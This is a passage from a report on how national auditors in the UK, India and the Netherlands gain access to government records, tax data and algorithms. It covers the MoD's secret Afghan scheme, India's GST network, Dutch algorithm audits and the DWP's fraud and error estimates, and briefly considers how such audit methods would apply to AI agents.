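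The estimated headcount has changed more. By February 2026, the ministry had cut its estimate for the secret scheme from 7,355 people to 4,926, mainly because it found that many of them qualified under the older scheme. At £120,000 each, this would reduce the cost of the secret scheme from about £880 million to £590 million. If the people who qualified under the older scheme were entitled to come anyway, the leak cost less than the ministry had thought, but the government's total bill is the same.

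The Public Accounts Committee asked the ministry to start recording the scheme's costs separately. The government refused, arguing that the two schemes offered nearly the same help through shared services and that separating their costs would be disproportionately complex. It offered instead to estimate each scheme's cost by multiplying the average cost per person resettled across both schemes by the number of people in that scheme.

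Estimating one scheme's cost from the average cost per person across all schemes is reasonable if the schemes cost about the same per person, but the average cannot show whether they do. If one scheme brought 900 people at £100,000 each and another brought 100 people at £200,000 each, the total would be £110 million and the average £110,000. The ministry would then report a cost of £11 million for the smaller scheme, which actually cost £20 million. The actual difference is probably much smaller, but an auditor could not confirm that from the average.

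### The missing provision

Secrecy also affected the ministry's accounts. Accounting rules generally require an organisation that is already committed to a probable future cost to record a provision, which is an estimate of what it will have to pay. The ministry had recorded its Afghan resettlement costs only as they arose, without considering whether it needed a provision for people it was already obliged to bring to the UK.

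In *Spending watchdog issues qualified opinions on Ministry of Defence accounts*, the NAO reported a £2.56 billion shortfall in the provisions for 2023-24. The sum covers both the Afghan schemes and unrelated personal injury claims, but the NAO did not give an amount for each. The ministry had to restate the accounts. Because Parliament had not authorised the expenditure, Davies also qualified his opinion on whether the ministry had spent money as Parliament intended.

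The NAO said it could not have challenged the accounting in its 2023-24 audit because the ministry had not told it about the leak or the new, secret scheme. This is a good explanation for the new scheme but a less convincing one for the older scheme, which also lacked a provision and had been public since April 2021.

Auditors who knew the size of the scheme might still not have investigated it for that reason alone. In the 2024-25 audit, Davies set materiality, the size of error that would matter to a reader of the accounts, at £1.58 billion for the ministry and its associated bodies. The £850 million estimate is little more than half of that, and other departments would pay part of it. Auditors can also treat a smaller sum as material because of its nature, and a large scheme unknown to Parliament would be a strong candidate if the auditors knew about it.

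### The ministry's reasons and the committee's criticism

David Williams, then the ministry's permanent secretary, or most senior official, decided not to brief Davies. Williams was also the ministry's accounting officer, responsible to Parliament for its spending. He explained his reasons in a letter of October 7, 2025, which Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary of the Ministry of Defence* (2025) summarises. He wrote that ministers had decided not to brief parliamentarians, and that telling Davies would "extend the circle of knowledge" without allowing meaningful scrutiny while the super-injunction lasted. It might also have made Davies's relationship with Parliament difficult.

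The concern about lives was serious, and a court had accepted it. The Information Commissioner's Office's response to the leak also gives Williams's argument about scrutiny some support. The regulator knew about the leak from the start but decided that the super-injunction and the classified material prevented it from investigating independently, so it oversaw the ministry's own investigation instead.

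But Davies could have done useful work without publishing anything. He could have challenged the missing provision, asked for a separate cost code under a harmless name, and tested the estimates as officials made them. Telling one more person, or a few with the necessary clearance, would have added little risk when journalists, lawyers and judges already knew about the breach. NAO staff can handle sensitive material, and for their 2026 report they reviewed documents at a higher classification without using them directly as evidence.

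Williams's point about Parliament is harder to answer. Davies would have had to keep a large secret from the committee he supports, perhaps while its members questioned the ministry about its budget. Briefing the committee's chair as well would have eased this problem. The High Court had noted in November 2023 that the injunction did not restrict what could be said in Parliament, so withholding the information from the committee was largely the government's choice.

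The Public Accounts Committee reached a similar conclusion on November 14, 2025. It found that the ministry could have told the committee's chair and Davies in confidence "but decided not to", and that neither the committee nor Davies had been able to do their jobs effectively. The permanent secretary had told the committee that the period was "deeply uncomfortable" for him as accounting officer.

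The Treasury's view of the rules also counts against the ministry. In August 2025, David Fairbrother, the Treasury official who advises departments on these rules, wrote to the committee that the Comptroller and Auditor General must receive the information he needs for his audit opinion even when the department cannot make it public (Beyond the Vote, *Letter from the Treasury Officer of Accounts at HM Treasury*, 2025).

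### The new guidance on super-injunctions

The committee asked for a procedure to prevent a repeat, and Fairbrother issued one on July 28, 2026. Under HM Treasury's *Sharing information covered by injunctions* (2026), an accounting officer whose department is considering a super-injunction must first consult the department's senior finance official, then tell ministers explicitly whether the court order needs to let the department inform the Comptroller and Auditor General. An accounting officer who thinks the department should withhold the information must make the case to ministers and record the reasons and how long they are likely to apply. The same process applies each time the department seeks to renew the order.

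This is an improvement because someone has to consider the auditor before the court sets the terms of an order. Once an order forbids disclosure, an official who briefs the auditor risks contempt of court. Auditors could also examine the written reasons later.

However, the guidance does not guarantee that the auditor will find out. Fairbrother wrote that it was not "appropriate or possible" to prescribe a specific course of action, since the courts decide what an order allows. The guidance records that the committee and the Comptroller and Auditor General "expect" to hear about any matter with potentially material financial consequences, but a finance official who considered only the size of the sum could decide that an £850 million scheme did not qualify. The accounting officer still makes the recommendation, as Williams did in effect, and nobody has to tell the auditor that the department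 has decided to withhold something. The guidance also covers only super-injunctions, so a department could keep a programme from its auditors by classifying it, without going to court.

### Records the auditor does not know about

A right to documents depends on someone asking for them. The ministry could keep Davies from learning about the scheme without refusing any request, so he had no refusal to challenge or report to Parliament. Stronger wording in section 8, or a power to sue like GAO's, would not have helped him. A duty to volunteer information would have been more useful, although it would still have relied on disclosure by officials who wanted to keep the scheme secret.

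Auditors can reduce this dependence if they have continuing access to the systems a department works in. Since May 2022, the ministry has used a casework system to decide which Afghans are eligible to come to the UK, and it handled both the older scheme and the secret one there. An auditor with a read-only account might have noticed a new group of cases in 2024 whose applicants did not meet the published criteria. Access to the accounting system would have been much less useful, because the ministry had not given the secret scheme its own code there.

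The ministry could have hidden the secret cases from the auditor's account, but an official would have had to restrict the account deliberately, and the system's logs might have recorded the change.

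## India's national auditor and the goods and services tax network

The Comptroller and Auditor General of India (CAG) knew which tax records it wanted, unlike Gareth Davies, who could not ask for the Afghan records because he did not know about them. But a separate company held the tax records. The CAG first asked for nationwide data on the goods and services tax in 2016 and got access in the financial year 2020-21.

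### The tax and the company behind it

The goods and services tax (GST) took effect on July 1, 2017. It replaced most of the indirect taxes that the central government and the states had charged separately, such as excise duty and state value added taxes. Businesses charge GST on their sales and claim a credit for the GST they paid on their purchases.

Suppose a furniture maker in Delhi charges Rs 180 of tax on a sale, and has paid Rs 90 of tax on timber from a supplier in Tamil Nadu. The furniture maker claims a credit for the Rs 90 and pays the government the other Rs 90. The credit is correct only if the supplier charged that tax. An auditor can check this by comparing the two firms' returns, which requires data from both Delhi and Tamil Nadu.

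The Goods and Services Tax Network (GSTN) is a non-profit company that runs the tax's computer network. It began in 2013 as a public-private partnership. According to the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Planning and Implementation of GST IT Project* (2019), about ten million taxpayers used its portal to register, file returns and pay. Tax officers approved registrations and assessed tax on separate back-end systems. The central tax board and nine states were building their own, while GSTN was building them for 20 other states. An auditor with only the portal's data could see what a taxpayer had declared, but not whether an officer had checked it.

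Under the older taxes, auditors checked a sample of files by hand. GST left them much less paper to inspect. Businesses applied for registration online, and an application counted as approved if no tax officer objected within three days. Auditors might then find no official's note, only a database record and the software's own checks. The CAG saw the change as an opportunity, because auditors with all the data could test every transaction instead of a sample.

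### What the auditor asked for and what it got

The CAG's *Report No. 11 of 2019* describes three years of requests. In 2016, the CAG asked the finance ministry's Department of Revenue for nationwide GST data. The department offered to supply data in response to specific queries. The CAG called this unworkable because, without the full data, auditors could not determine what to ask or run their algorithms. Homeland Security's auditors had a similar problem with predefined extracts.

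The tax board eventually supplied only management reports, with totals for each state or regional tax office. These totals hide the kind of error an auditor looks for. For example, one taxpayer in Chennai claimed the same credit of Rs 571 million twice in August 2017, on two different forms, and did not reverse the extra claim until the following July. A search of the individual records could find the duplicate in seconds, but a regional total would just include both claims.

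That credit was one of the "transitional" credits that businesses carried over from the old taxes. By September 2017, businesses had claimed more than Rs 650 billion in these credits from the central government, over twice the central GST collected in the first two months. The tax board gave its officers a list of 50,000 claims to verify. The auditors asked for data on the credits three times in 2018, but the board did not give them even this list.

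The auditors therefore chose tax offices using other measures of risk and examined 2,119 claims there. In 309 of them, or 15%, officers had missed problems involving Rs 3.9 billion. The CAG inferred that the other claims probably contained many errors. That inference is reasonable, but 15% is not an estimate of the national error rate, because the auditors did not choose the offices at random.

Auditing one office at a time can also miss businesses with no assigned office, because they might not appear in any office's files. In May 2019, the ministry said that 42,428 registrations under the tax board still had no office assigned to them.

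The CAG warned that without full access, certifying the government's revenue "may become difficult", but it did not refuse to do so. Its conclusions about whether taxpayers and officials had followed the law rested on limited field audits. Parliament received the report on July 30, 2019, according to the CAG's *Audit Report on GST Tabled in Parliament* (2019).

### The 2018 audit of GSTN's software

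Before the tax began, Business Standard's *CAG, GSTN hold ground on audit* (2017) reported that the CAG and GSTN disagreed about the CAG's access to the company's own books and to the tax data. They agreed only that the CAG could audit the IT systems.

The auditors did so between May and October 2018, and the CAG acknowledged the company's cooperation. GSTN's staff walked them through the system. The auditors tried out forms in a test version, then in the live one, and analysed live data. GSTN had divided its database into four parts, and the auditors used one of them for most checks.

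This was enough for the auditors to find rules that the software did not enforce. The law lets small businesses use a simplified scheme but excludes some, such as those that sell across state lines. Among 37,225 businesses in the scheme, the auditors found 679 that appeared to belong to excluded categories.

The auditors also found 168 taxpayers registered under both the simplified scheme and the normal one, which the law forbids. GSTN said it had introduced an automatic check in October 2018, but when the auditors looked again in January 2019, they found 358 such taxpayers. By then, GSTN had reported fixing nine of the problems the auditors had raised, but four of the nine remained. If the auditors had had to rely on GSTN's assurances, they would probably have closed all nine.

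### The objections to sharing nationwide data

According to Scroll.in, which cited The Times of India, GSTN refused to share taxpayers' data because, it argued, the CAG did not have the same rights over a private firm as over a public body, and the GSTN portal merely passed information through. The second argument is weak because taxpayers created the records on the portal.

The CAG answered the first argument at a meeting of the GST Council, which oversees the tax and is made up of the central finance minister and ministers from the states. The minutes (GST Council, 2019) show that the CAG's staff cited audit regulations from 2007, which give auditors access to IT systems that a public body runs itself or that "any other agency" runs on its behalf. On this reading, it did not matter who owned GSTN. The CAG had written the regulations itself, though under a power that Parliament gave it.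 They are clearer than the UK's rules, under which access to a contractor's records can depend on whether the department controls them. A rule like India's would help an auditor who needed an AI model held by a supplier.

The CAG had also built a tool to collect the data, after discussions with GSTN and the Department of Revenue. The tool would request read-only data through GSTN's existing interfaces without affecting the live system, and auditors would then run their own queries on the copy. This arrangement falls between an extract and direct access, because no official would prepare each file but the auditors would still have to rely on GSTN's interfaces to return every record.

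Officials worried that sharing live data could affect tax administration, that auditors would see information that tax officers might not, and that the tax was still in transition. The read-only tool addressed the concern about live data. The breadth of access was a more serious concern because the database held sensitive business information from across the country. The CAG promised security measures, but broad access was also the purpose of its request.

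Thomas Isaac, Kerala's finance minister, did not want auditors to interfere with tax officers' legal decisions before the officers had finished their work. This is a better argument for delaying auditors' objections than for withholding data, because an auditor can read a return without deciding the case. Isaac also recalled that a digital audit of Kerala's old value added tax had produced almost 20,000 objections, mostly because of mismatched data. This was a fair warning, because officials have to investigate each mismatch, even if it turns out to be only a typing error. Isaac wanted auditors to share the measures of risk they used.

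The GST Council referred the matter to its Law Committee. A year later, on June 12, 2020, an official told ministers that there had been several rounds of talks with the CAG but that much work remained. The Council "took note", according to its minutes (GST Council, 2020).

### Access from 2020-21

According to the CAG's *Report No. 20 of 2026* (2026), auditors received access to nationwide data and to the tax board's back-end systems during the 2020-21 financial year, which ended on March 31, 2021. On March 20, 2021, VATupdate's *CAG could get more access to taxpayers data* (2021) relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that the CAG was still seeking unrestricted access to data on GSTN's servers. Both accounts could be right if the access came in the last days of the financial year, or if the tax board opened its systems before GSTN did.

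The chapter of the 2026 report that records the access does not set out its terms, such as whether the auditors use the tool they proposed in 2019 or have to work on GSTN's premises. If they must ask GSTN's staff to run each query, they do not have direct access.

GSTN became fully government-owned in 2022, with the central government holding half and the states the other half. This removed the argument that GSTN was a private company, but the auditors had already obtained nationwide data.

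### Findings before and after access

The clearest change is in how auditors choose what to examine. Before 2020-21, they assessed the risks of each tax office, but they can now pick a subject and look for risky taxpayers across the country. For the 2026 report, they chose construction work, scored taxpayers on 12 measures of risk and selected 715 from 69 regional offices. At state level, the CAG's *Department's Oversight on GST Payments and Return Filing*, on Haryana, likewise describes a "data-driven" sample of deviations that the auditors had already identified.

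The table compares this work with the earlier audits. The figures for October 2018 to March 2020 come from the CAG's *Audit Mandate, Audit Universe and Response to Audit* (2021).

| Subject and period of audit | Nationwide data? | Examined | With problems | Sum involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitional credits, 2018-19 | No | 2,119 claims | 309 (15%) | Rs 3.9 billion |
| Transitional credits, October 2018 to March 2020 | No | 5,822 claims | 1,182 (20%) | Rs 5.4 billion |
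| Refunds, October 2018 to March 2020 | No | 4,736 claims | 280 (6%) | Rs 0.16 billion |
| Construction, 2024-25 and 2025-26 | Yes | 715 taxpayers | 522 (73%) | Rs 1.9 billion |

The jump to 73% does not show that access made auditors several times better at finding errors. A taxpayer has more chances to make a mistake over two years than in a single claim, and the auditors chose these taxpayers because they looked risky. Some of the problems were also minor, such as failing to declare a service code. A fairer test would have been to search all the transitional credits again with the full data and count what the field audits had missed.

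The sums in the CAG's published findings on indirect taxes also grew, from Rs 12.4 billion across 297 findings for 2018-19 and 2019-20 together to Rs 240.6 billion across seven findings for 2022-23. This is consistent with auditors having moved from individual cases to nationwide subjects, but the figures include older taxes as well as GST, so they are weak evidence about access. The ministry at least partly accepted findings worth Rs 221.8 billion for 2022-23, but had recovered only Rs 1.5 billion by May 31, 2026.

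The CAG found 1,334 deviations worth Rs 4 billion, including those in smaller parts of the construction audit that the table leaves out. The department accepted 903 of them, worth Rs 2.7 billion. For comparison, the central government's GST revenue was Rs 9.6 trillion in 2023-24.

In another 431 cases, the auditors could not resolve mismatches in the data worth a much larger sum, Rs 27.3 billion, because they did not receive the invoices, agreements and ledgers they needed to check them. The tax department did not hold these records and had to get them from the taxpayers. Some of the mismatches may have had innocent explanations, as Isaac had warned. In 22 cases, returns or financial statements were missing from the department's own system.

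The auditors used nationwide data to decide where to look, but they still needed documents from outside the system to prove that someone had underpaid. It is also unclear whether the CAG has gained the full assurance it hoped for in 2019. The prefaces to its *Report No. 25 of 2025* (2025) and to the 2026 report still describe findings that came to light in a "test audit".

The 2026 report also covers a third audit of GSTN's software, which followed up 56 problems left over from the first two. GSTN had fixed 38 of them. The auditors found that five others persisted after GSTN had tried to correct them. One of these five concerned the calculations that divide tax revenue between the central government and the states, where an error could give a state the wrong amount without any taxpayer noticing.

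Even a complete copy of the GST data cannot reveal a sale that neither side reported. Income tax investigators discovered that some builders had taken "on-money", payments that they kept out of their accounts, and the CAG's auditors found that the builders had not paid GST on them. The CAG recommended that the two tax boards coordinate and use such discoveries to work out how much GST builders owe.

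## The Dutch Court of Audit's tests of government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), the Dutch supreme audit institution, has developed a general method for checking the software that agencies use to make or support decisions, and applied it to nine algorithms in 2022. The Court defines an algorithm as any set of rules that a computer follows automatically to solve a problem or answer a question. This covers both a short chain of if-then rules for housing benefit and image recognition software.

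### The framework

The Netherlands Court of Audit first published the framework in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The Dutch cabinet had just resigned over discrimination and other abuses in the tax authority's search for benefit fraud. Computable, a Dutch trade publication, reported that the study looked at 86 algorithms, including the one the tax authority had used in that search. Few guidelines for auditing algorithms existed, so the Court wrote its own and tested them on three algorithms.

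The framework has 63 questions in four areas, each linked to a risk:

- **Governance** (8 questions). Has the agency set a purpose for the algorithm, assigned responsibility for it and put its agreements with suppliers in writing? Does it reassess the risks regularly?
- **Model and data** (24 questions). Can the agency explain the model? Are the data representative? Does the agency check for bias, meaning unwanted systematic errors that affect particular people or groups?
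- **Privacy** (15 questions). Has the agency assessed the effect on people's privacy where the law requires it? Does it collect only the personal data it needs?
- **IT controls** (16 questions). Who can see or change the algorithm? Does the agency test changes, keep logs and make backups?

The Court covers the fifth theme, ethics, by linking many of the 63 questions to principles such as fairness and human oversight rather than by asking separate questions.

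Most of the questions are about what the agency does to control the algorithm, and few are directly about whether its results are right. The Court took the questions from existing laws and standards, including an international standard for information security. This later helped it answer agencies that disputed its findings.

### How the Court tested nine algorithms

According to the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the Court chose the nine algorithms it tested by looking for ones that were in use, strongly affected people or businesses, and seemed especially likely to be used badly. It also wanted a mix of policy areas and technologies.

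| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Makes some decisions automatically? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic offences to names and addresses | No | Passed |
| Inlichtingenbureau | Alerts municipalities to welfare payments they should check | No | Passed |
| CBR (driving licences) | Helps assess medical fitness to drive | Yes | Passed |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Scores the risk of applications for pandemic business support | Yes | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
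| Benefits department | Assesses housing benefit applications | Yes | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Yes | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | No | Failed in several areas |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | No | Failed in several areas |
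| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of photographs for identity documents | No | Failed in several areas |

The Court looked for likely problems, so six failures out of nine is not an estimate of the failure rate across government. It also tested only algorithms in use, which excluded the benefits department's notorious model for selecting risky applications. The department had stopped using it in July 2020, and the Dutch data protection authority had found the model's use of nationality discriminatory.

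The auditors asked each organisation to explain how it had limited every risk in the framework and to support its answers with documents. They also interviewed staff and observed what staff showed them during the interviews. At least two auditors assessed the evidence, sent their assessment to the organisation for comment, and revised it based on the reply and any new documents.

The auditors rated each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective, and then judged how much risk remained. An ineffective control meant high risk unless the context or another safeguard reduced it. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on one or more of the most important points.

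The auditors were also able to look at the models and explain in outline how they worked. But the Court does not list the code, data or settings it examined for each model, and its description of the method does not mention reperformance or direct access to the systems.

Relying on documents from the agencies can also produce mistakes. The Court wrote in its draft that the National Office for Identity Data had no public privacy policy, then removed the passage after the office showed that it had one. The office had an incentive to correct this mistake, but an agency has no such incentive when missing documents make it look better.

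### What the audit found

Six of the nine organisations did not know whether only authorised staff could access or change their algorithm and its data. An unauthorised person could therefore have altered how an algorithm decided cases, though the Court did not report that anyone had done so.

Most organisations did not check for bias. Of the nine organisations, only the police and the National Office for Identity Data had not carried out a privacy assessment. The police had also collected data on nationality that they did not use in their calculations.

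The auditors also found that not all the organisations compared an algorithm's input with its output to check whether any cases had gone missing. Many relied on error messages and assumed that if there were none, the system had processed everything, but a program may skip a record without producing an error message.

The business support scheme shows the limits of checking controls. The Enterprise Agency's algorithm compared each application with other government data, such as tax returns. Firms whose applications it rated low risk received their money within five days, without an official reviewing the case. Officials decided all the other applications, so the algorithm never refused anyone by itself.

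The agency used its experience to improve the algorithm, but it had not analysed the differences between what firms requested and what it granted. The Court concluded that nobody could say whether the agency was approving and refusing the right applications. The auditors could have investigated this themselves by re-deciding a random sample of automatic approvals from the original evidence.

The three algorithms that passed were all technically simple. One was used by the Collection Agency, which had a written agreement with the vehicle authority on service quality and regularly monitored performance and disruptions. These are good reasons to expect fines to reach the right people, but they do not show how many went to the wrong address.

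The state secretary for digitalisation asked officials in the ministries whether it was responsible to keep using the six algorithms that failed. Based on their assessments, she concluded that the algorithms could responsibly stay in use while the organisations fixed the problems. Some of the organisations disputed the Court's conclusions, and the Court called the responses from the police and the migration directorate worrying.

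### The passport photograph software

The National Office for Identity Data had paid an outside supplier to develop and run the software that checks photographs. The contract had no clear terms on the algorithm, so the office could not verify that the software still worked properly and did not know which characteristics of a photograph it used.

The auditors, too, were unable to find out whether the photograph software used nationality or similar characteristics. It was the only one of the nine algorithms whose variables they could not see. They established that the algorithms of six other organisations did not use such characteristics. The remaining two organisations had a legal reason to use them, because residence or nationality affects who qualifies for a pension or housing benefit.

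The Court mainly worried that the software might reject photographs of people from some groups more often than others. The Court had no evidence of this, and the software may have worked well.

The office could have tested this without the supplier's code if it could run its own photographs through the software. Suppose it collected 1,000 photographs of people with lighter skin and 1,000 of people with darker skin, all of which trained staff had judged acceptable. If the software rejected 20 from the first group and 60 from the second, the error rates would be 2% and 6%. Chance alone would very rarely produce a difference that large in samples of this size.

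Such a test would reveal the unequal treatment but not its cause, which might be the supplier's training data or the way the software measures contrast. To find the cause, the office would need the supplier's help. The result would also apply only to the version tested, so the office would have to know when the supplier changed the software and then repeat the test.

The Court recommended that agencies compare an algorithm's results between groups for as long as they use it, and that they agree on its goals and risks with suppliers when they buy it. The contract is probably also the best place to secure access for auditors, because a right to see everything an agency holds is of little use if the agency has no information about the model.

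### The 2024 survey of AI systems

In 2024, the Court asked 70 government organisations to list the AI systems they were using or testing, or had tested in the previous five years. Three ministries answered together, so the results cover 69 organisations. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024) reports 433 systems: 120 in use, 167 in ongoing experiments, 141 discontinued and five whose status was unknown.

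The organisations had assessed the risks of only 132 of the 287 systems they were using or testing. They had not assessed 81, and did not know whether they had assessed the other 74. Some said that an experiment was too early for an assessment, which is reasonable if the system does not yet affect anyone. But a third of the systems that the organisations themselves considered high-risk had no assessment.

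Even the figure of 132 may be too high, because most of these assessments were about privacy, some were only quick scans, and the Court did not check their quality.

The organisations also classified their systems under the EU's AI Act, which imposes strict requirements on high-risk systems. They put 155 systems in the lowest category and 30 in the high-risk one. The Court warned that the rules give organisations an incentive to choose a lower category. Three organisations put their systems for comparing fingerprints in three different categories. All three could have been right, because the category depends on how an organisation uses a system.

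Ewout Irrgang of the Court said, "You can only control the risks when you know them" (NL Times, *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems; risks often unclear*, 2024). The survey relied on the organisations to report their own systems, and the Court did not check whether the lists were accurate or complete. It followed up on blank answers, but this could not reveal a system that an organisation had left out.

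An organisation might omit a system without meaning to. One organisation told the Court that IT products increasingly contain AI, so an agency could buy AI without knowing it. A few organisations were not certain whether they were using systems that the EU was about to ban.

The survey also excluded military and national security systems, staff use of tools such as ChatGPT on personal accounts, and software that follows rules written by people. This last exclusion would have ruled out most of the nine algorithms in the 2022 audit. An agency could therefore have truthfully reported that it used no AI even if it used a decision tree to approve thousands of benefit applications.

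Auditors could estimate how many systems an agency's list leaves out by comparing it with independent records, such as software invoices and network traffic to AI suppliers. Suppose an agency lists 40 systems, and the auditors find 20 in the independent records, 16 of which are on the list. If the 20 are typical, the list covers about 80% of the agency's systems, so the true total is about 50. This estimate would probably still be too low, because both the agency and the auditors could easily miss a free tool or a new feature in existing software.

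The public algorithm register contained only 22 of the 433 systems, so it would not have been much help as a comparison. Agencies did not have to register every system.

### Customs and the police in 2025 and 2026

The Netherlands Court of Audit has continued to examine algorithms in its annual audits of ministries. In January 2025, it also reported that central government had started using cloud services without thoroughly considering the risks, according to the Court's *ICT and open data* page.

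One audit for 2025 covered Customs, which uses an algorithm in its checks on strategic goods passing through the Netherlands. The government controls these goods to prevent undesirable uses abroad. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2026) called for improvements to the algorithm and rated the export control policy as mediocre. It was also hard to establish how much the checks helped to prevent misuse of the goods. This question matters more than whether Customs has documented its algorithm properly, but it is harder to answer because the misuse would happen in another country.

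Customs depends largely on the tax authority to maintain its IT systems and does not know enough about the risks in them.

The Court also examined iTrechter, a police system that uses profiles, and gave some of the results in its answers to questions from the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026). As with their crime prediction system in 2022, the police had not carried out a formal privacy assessment. They did give objective reasons for the characteristics in the profiles, and a public prosecutor reviewed those reasons. The Court considered that this reduced the risk of direct discrimination, but it found no measures against indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral characteristic disadvantages one group. For about half the profiles the Court examined, the police had not explicitly justified their need for the personal data.

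Members of parliament also asked why the police could not always let the auditors inspect the system's security. The Court answered that some of the software was so old that the police could not demonstrate whether it followed common security principles. The police intend to replace it. The auditors did not get the evidence, even though the police, unlike the US Department of Homeland Security, were not withholding access to a database. An agency that buys an AI system without adequate logs could create the same problem for its auditors.

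### The joint guide to auditing machine learning

The Dutch framework covers all kinds of algorithms. The Court also helped write a guide to machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules that people wrote. According to INTOSAI Journal's *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, Norway's audit office developed the guide with data scientists from the audit institutions of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK. They published it in November 2020 and updated it in 2023.

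The guide draws on scientific research, audits of conventional software and pilot audits of machine learning, according to the *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* from the German audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof. It includes a catalogue of audit topics, chosen according to risk, with methods for testing them. A spreadsheet guides auditors through the work. According to the summary in AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, the guide is meant for auditors who have some knowledge of quantitative methods but need not be experts in machine learning.

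How far such an auditor could get without specialist help depends on the test. The main ways to test a machine-learning model differ in what they require:

| Test | Material needed | Skills needed |
|---|---|---|
| Review how the agency built and approved the model | Project documents, interviews | General and IT auditing |
| Compare predictions with what really happened | Predictions and known outcomes for cases the model did not learn from | Statistics |
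| Compare error rates between groups | The same, plus data on who belongs to each group | Statistics, discrimination law |
| Run past cases through the model again | The original inputs and a working copy of the right version, with its settings | Programming |
| Train the model again | The training data, code and settings, and enough computing power | Data science |

A document review is the easiest test to arrange, but it leaves auditors dependent on the agency's own measurements, which can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose 500 of 10,000 benefit claims are wrong. A model that flags no claims will be right about the other 9,500, so the agency can correctly report 95% accuracy. An auditor with the individual predictions and outcomes would see that the model missed all 500 wrong claims.

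Those outcomes must also be reliable. If officials investigate only the claims that a model flags, nobody learns how many errors the model missed. To estimate that number, the auditors would need results from investigating a random sample of all claims.

Rerunning past cases is a form of reperformance. Retraining the model tests whether the agency has described the model's development correctly. The retrained model may differ slightly from the original because training often involves chance, so auditors would compare the two models' overall performance instead of expecting identical answers.

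Auditors did not yet routinely need these more demanding tests when the guide appeared. The National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* reported that the UK auditors were not coming across many machine-learning models in decision-making, though they expected more. Norway's audit office, Riksrevisjonen, has since drawn on both the guide and the Dutch framework for its own *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*.

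### Applying the method to AI agents

The Dutch audit produced useful results without unusual technical access. It showed that agencies had neglected basic controls, and that one agency did not understand software it depended on. But it mostly tested fairly simple programs. Only the photograph software and the police's crime prediction system were technically complex, and neither made decisions automatically.

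The Court wrote in 2021 that self-learning algorithms would have to meet stricter standards. AI agents pose a further difficulty because they carry out tasks in several steps and can use many systems. To handle a benefit claim, for example, an agent might read a letter, look up the claimant's income in a tax database, update the case file and order a payment. Even if each system passed its own audit, the agent could still take the income figure from the wrong year.

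The framework treats an algorithm as one program with a defined purpose, input and output. With an agent, auditors would also need to follow each case from one system to the next and see what information the agent had at each step. Comparing the number of applications with the number of decisions would reveal a missing claim but not a wrong income figure.

Many of the framework's IT questions would still apply to agents. Auditors would need to know which systems an agent can reach, who can change its instructions and whether the logs identify it. The question about conflicting access rights would be particularly important if the same agent could both approve a claim and pay it.

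The governance questions would be harder to use. In 2022, the auditors relied on staff to explain the algorithms and on documents to support those explanations. In an AI-run agency, an AI system might write those documents, and few staff could tell whether they were accurate. The four algorithms that made some decisions automatically sent any application that did not meet all the conditions to an official. If another AI system took over the official's work, the auditors would have to test its decisions too.

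## The UK benefits department's error estimates and fraud model

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions publishes an annual estimate of how much benefit it has paid wrongly, and the NAO relies on that estimate in its opinion on the department's accounts. The department also tests its own fraud-detection model for bias. The NAO rechecks individual cases behind the estimate, but its published reports on the model describe tests by the department, not by the NAO.

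### How the department estimates fraud and error

The department can't investigate every claim, so it reviews a random sample. For the 2025-26 estimate, a specialist team of its own staff reviewed 13,043 claims, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026). Of these, 3,998 were for Universal Credit, a monthly payment for people who are out of work or on low incomes. The process has five steps:

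1. Analysts pick claims at random from those in payment.
2. A reviewer checks the department's files to see whether officials paid the right amount, given what the claimant had told them.
3. The reviewer interviews the claimant, usually by telephone, and asks for evidence such as bank statements.
4. The reviewer compares the new evidence with the claim and classifies any overpayment as fraud, claimant error (an honest mistake) or official error.
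5. Analysts apply the error rate in the sample to total spending on the benefit.

For Universal Credit, the overpayment rate was 8.5%. Applied to spending of £79.2 billion, that gives overpayments of about £6.7 billion.

The sample covered only 0.07% of Universal Credit claims, but the estimate's precision depends mainly on how many claims the team reviews, not on their share of the total. If reviewers found that the department had overpaid 25% of 4,000 claimants, the true share of all claimants overpaid would probably be within about 1.3 percentage points of 25%. This assumes the reviewers judged each claim correctly.

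The interview is the most valuable step because a bank statement can reveal an undeclared job that a reviewer working only from the case file would miss.

When claimants don't respond, the department stops their benefit and counts the case as fraud. In 2022-23, claimants who gave up their benefit instead of cooperating accounted for £833 million, or 15%, of Universal Credit overpayments, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2023). Assuming fraud is reasonable for many of them, since a person with a genuine claim needs the money, but illness or vulnerability could also explain why they didn't respond. The department now removes the assumed fraud from its estimate if the person later reclaims and supplies the evidence, which cut the 2024-25 estimate by £130 million.

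The sample also misses some errors. Reviewers do not check whether claimants qualify for the extra Universal Credit that about two million households get because of poor health. The department expects that checking this would reveal about £610 million in overpayments that claimants could not reasonably have known about. The sample leaves out people whose claims the department wrongly refused, though it used appeals data for some benefits to argue that this has little effect on its estimate.

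### What the NAO rechecks

The table shows the main results from the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2025) and *Report on Accounts* (2026).

| | 2024-25 | 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayments, all benefits | 3.3% (£9.5 billion) | 3.2% (£9.9 billion) |
| Overpayments, excluding State Pension | 6.2% (£9.3 billion) | 6.0% (£9.7 billion) |
| Overpayments, Universal Credit | 9.7% (£6.4 billion) | 8.5% (£6.7 billion) |
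| Underpayments due to official error, all benefits | 0.4% (£1.2 billion) | 0.4% (£1.2 billion) |

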